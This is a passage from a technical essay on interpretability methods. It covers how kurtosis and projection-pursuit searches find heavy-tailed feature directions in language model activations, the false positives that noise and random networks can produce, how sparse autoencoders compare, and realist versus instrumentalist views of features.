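Latents in the later layers of the trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens, while most in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores can't show that autoencoders find more than a random network contains, not that they find nothing more. They didn't measure kurtosis, but the embedding example suggests it would have the same weakness.

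A random network may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders could reconstruct sparse toy data with much sparser codes than they needed for Gaussian data, but the difference nearly disappeared after both datasets passed through a random two-layer network. They leave open how much of their result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random layers.

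#### Patterns found in noise

A search can find heavy tails in pure noise by pointing u at a single token's activation vector. This adds about m²/N to the kurtosis over N tokens in m dimensions. With m = 768, that is 0.6 for a million tokens but 59 for 10,000.

The whole histogram can be misleading too, if tokens are scarce enough. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied Gaussian noise as the number of dimensions m and the number of samples N both grow. Their results depend on the ratio m/N:

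- If m/N grows without limit, some direction gives a histogram close to any shape we choose. Prescribing N projections means solving N linear equations for the m entries of u, which is easy when m is much larger.
- If m/N approaches a positive constant, some non-Gaussian shapes are possible and others are not.
- If m/N goes to zero, every direction looks Gaussian.

However, a search restricted to directions that use only a few coordinates finds only Gaussian histograms at any ratio. Bickel and colleagues warn that their results limit what independent component analysis (ICA) can detect. For a million tokens from GPT-2 small, m/N is 0.0008, so the histogram's shape is fairly reliable. The kurtosis is less reliable, because a single token can change it without visibly changing the shape.

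Even when noise contains a strange projection, a practical search may not find it. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterised exactly which histograms a large class of algorithms, including many that follow gradients, can reach in Gaussian noise. Their condition implies that any histogram of the absolute values |u·x| that these algorithms can reach is within √(m/N) standard deviations of the Gaussian one, measured by the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For the GPT-2 sample this limit is 0.028 standard deviations, and moving one token's projection out to √m would be enough to reach it.

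Liu and Han's direction for the word "after" is far beyond that limit. If all its active scores are close to the two published ones, at about 22.5 standard deviations, its distance from a Gaussian is more than 0.6. Noise therefore can't plausibly explain that direction, although it could explain one with an excess kurtosis of 0.5.

We can also reduce the risk by searching fewer dimensions. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) examines whether we can remove dimensions known in advance to contain only Gaussian noise without changing the target of the search.

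### Features that kurtosis misses

Some features are active too often to have heavy tails. Autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B contain latents active on more than a tenth of tokens, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes what many of them do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. In layer 25, others promote words that start with a particular letter, and the one for R is active on 16% of tokens. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers the positive and negative sides of one line.

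Without interference, a direction that records the token's position in a passage of fixed length has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, because every position is equally common. The direction for R would have an excess kurtosis of about 16 if its active values were normally distributed, but only 1.4 if they were always the same. An on-off feature active on 21% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of zero, so kurtosis can't distinguish it from a Gaussian. Searching for unusually low kurtosis would find the position feature but not the on-off feature.

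A feature with Gaussian values is harder to find, because its histogram looks like that of a random direction. A linear probe could still find it, because the probe is trained on labels, which contain information that the histogram lacks.

Interference can hide even very sparse features, especially if we have to search for their directions. With a million features in 768 dimensions, far beyond the m²/3 limit, the excess kurtosis is 0.22 along a feature direction and 0.18 along a random one. A million tokens are enough to measure this difference of 0.04 if we already have the direction, since the standard error is about 0.005. They aren't enough if we have to search for it, because pointing u at a single token's activation raises the measured excess kurtosis by about 0.6.

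This comparison gives a minimum sample size for a search based on the fourth power. A feature adds about 3m²/(nK) to the kurtosis along its own direction, and a single token adds m²/N. The feature is the higher peak only if

N > nK/3

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the number of tokens the search needs doesn't depend on it. With K = 50, the search needs more than about 410,000 tokens for 24,576 features and 17 million for a million features. Fluctuations that involve many tokens at once probably raise the requirement further.

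Sparse autoencoders can also miss features that are recoverable from the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The number of features is close to m²/3, where m is the number of dimensions, so a feature direction has only about twice the kurtosis of a random one. When all the features were equally frequent, three of the four autoencoder types they trained recovered almost none. One of these found only three of the 3,200 directions, counting a match as a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features. The other three types had learned different directions that still explained about 67% of the variance.

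When feature frequencies ranged from about one in 300,000 to one in 16, the best autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. So a network may represent a property even if no autoencoder latent matches it.

### A fair test

Each of the false positives above has its own check.

| Possible explanation for the heavy tails | Result that would support it |
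|---|---|
| Activation vectors vary in length | Random directions on the same data have equally heavy tails |
| The search fitted a few tokens | The excess kurtosis disappears on new documents |
| The text is sparse, and training added nothing | The same property gives equally heavy tails in an untrained network |
| The network doesn't use the direction | Changing activations along it has no more effect than changing them along a random direction |

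The comparison with random directions is fair for a direction chosen without looking at kurtosis, such as one from an autoencoder. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) suggests a natural scale for this comparison, which is the number of random directions we would expect to try before finding one that is equally non-Gaussian. A direction found by searching for high kurtosis needs a stricter comparison, because it was selected for the property we are measuring. We can run the same search on artificial data without features, which we make by drawing Gaussian vectors with the covariance of the real whitened activations and rescaling them to the same lengths as those activations. Any excess kurtosis found in these data comes from the search or from the lengths.

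To check a direction on new documents, we find it using one set and measure its kurtosis on another. In the example with 10,000 tokens of noise, the excess kurtosis of 59 would fall to about zero. Splitting the data by document is safer than splitting it by token, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a phrase.

Comparing with an untrained network is informative when we know what the trained one should have learned. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of a transformer trained on chess transcripts, then used the latents to reconstruct the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 on the trained transformer but only 0.01 on a randomly initialised one.

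The same study shows how scores can mislead. Probes on the random model scored 0.89 for castling rights, because these depend partly on the move number, which can be read from the transcript. At layer 1 of the trained model, board reconstruction scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were counted and 0.01 when they were excluded.

A direction that fails this check may still be important, because the check only tests whether training produced the structure, not whether the network uses it. The direction for "after", for example, might be just as heavy-tailed in an untrained network because it responds to a single word, but a language model surely needs information about the word it has just processed.

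To show that a feature is there, we have to intervene on the activations, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* does. Part of the activation space has little direct effect on which word comes next. In layer 25, 0.4% of latents have reading directions with more than a fifth of their length in that part, and 75% of these latents are dense. The researchers replaced the activations' component along each of the most strongly aligned latents with a constant, and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the next word. Several latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones. For the strongest, the effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the final rescaling of the activation vector fixed, so the direction appears to act mainly through that rescaling. A search for heavy tails would probably have missed most latents of this kind, because they are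 dense.

Some intervention tests separate trained directions from random ones where interpretability scores don't. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at editing individual facts, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. But Shi and colleagues reported that random writing directions did much worse than trained ones in GPT-2 small when a few edits had to reproduce the effect of changing the names in a sentence.

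The evidence from interventions is still weak for directions chosen by their non-Gaussianity. Liu and Han removed small sets of components and checked whether this damaged a probe for one concept while sparing probes for others. ICA did better than public autoencoders when the number of components removed was small or medium. But Shi and colleagues report that Chanin audited this test and advised against using it. Its scores varied by up to 23% between repeated runs on the same autoencoder, and in one setting they fell as the autoencoders trained. The test also measures only the effect on probes, so it doesn't show whether the language model's output depends on these directions.

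### Realist and instrumentalist readings

A realist about features thinks they exist in the activations whether or not anyone looks for them. The recovery theorems are the best argument for this view. If the sparse model holds, the data determine the 2n maxima, so two analysts who start from different directions and expect the network to represent different things should end up with the same list. With Gaussian data, they could choose different rotations that fit equally well.

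Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious case in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate the data. Under further assumptions, a network trained to classify the data represents a linear transformation of these variables, and sparse coding can then recover the variables themselves, though not their order. To illustrate this, they added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both.

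Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming such variables is controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality". They argue that the theory also works if features are just functions one can extract from the data. In that weaker version, the directions are still objective, but the features need not cause anything.

In either version, the data determine unique directions only if the model is right. For example, if overlapping features always fire together, two analysts would agree on the features' average direction, which is not a feature direction.

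An instrumentalist accepts that certain directions stand out in the data, but treats features as a convenient summary. Kurtosis describes how activations are distributed, but what the network computes depends on how later weights act on them. If no later layer used a heavy-tailed direction, changing the activations along it would have no effect on the network's output.

Untrained networks provide a less contrived example. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear map can read the logical AND of every pair of inputs from a suitable random one-layer network. If two independent inputs are each active on 1% of tokens, their AND is active on 0.01%. An error-free readout of it would have an excess kurtosis of about 10,000, even though nothing in the network depends on the AND.

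In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The third is recovering the feature's direction from the data, and the fifth is changing the network's behaviour by intervening on the feature. The highest is an account in terms of features that predicts the results of new interventions. A heavy-tailed maximum that persists on new documents supports a claim at the third level, if the sparse model holds. The realist can make that claim without any intervention, but needs evidence from the higher levels to call the direction a unit of the network's computation.

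A network can also use a direction that has no fixed meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports pairs of opposite latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that seem to mark which of a passage's main ideas is being discussed. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Steering along these pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the matching idea. For the pairs that responded best, a language model acting as judge could not identify which idea a continuation matched in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% of cases when given examples from other passages. The pairs may represent some general property that nobody has described. If they don't, the network is using directions that don't fit the additive model, in which each direction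 represents the same property on every token.
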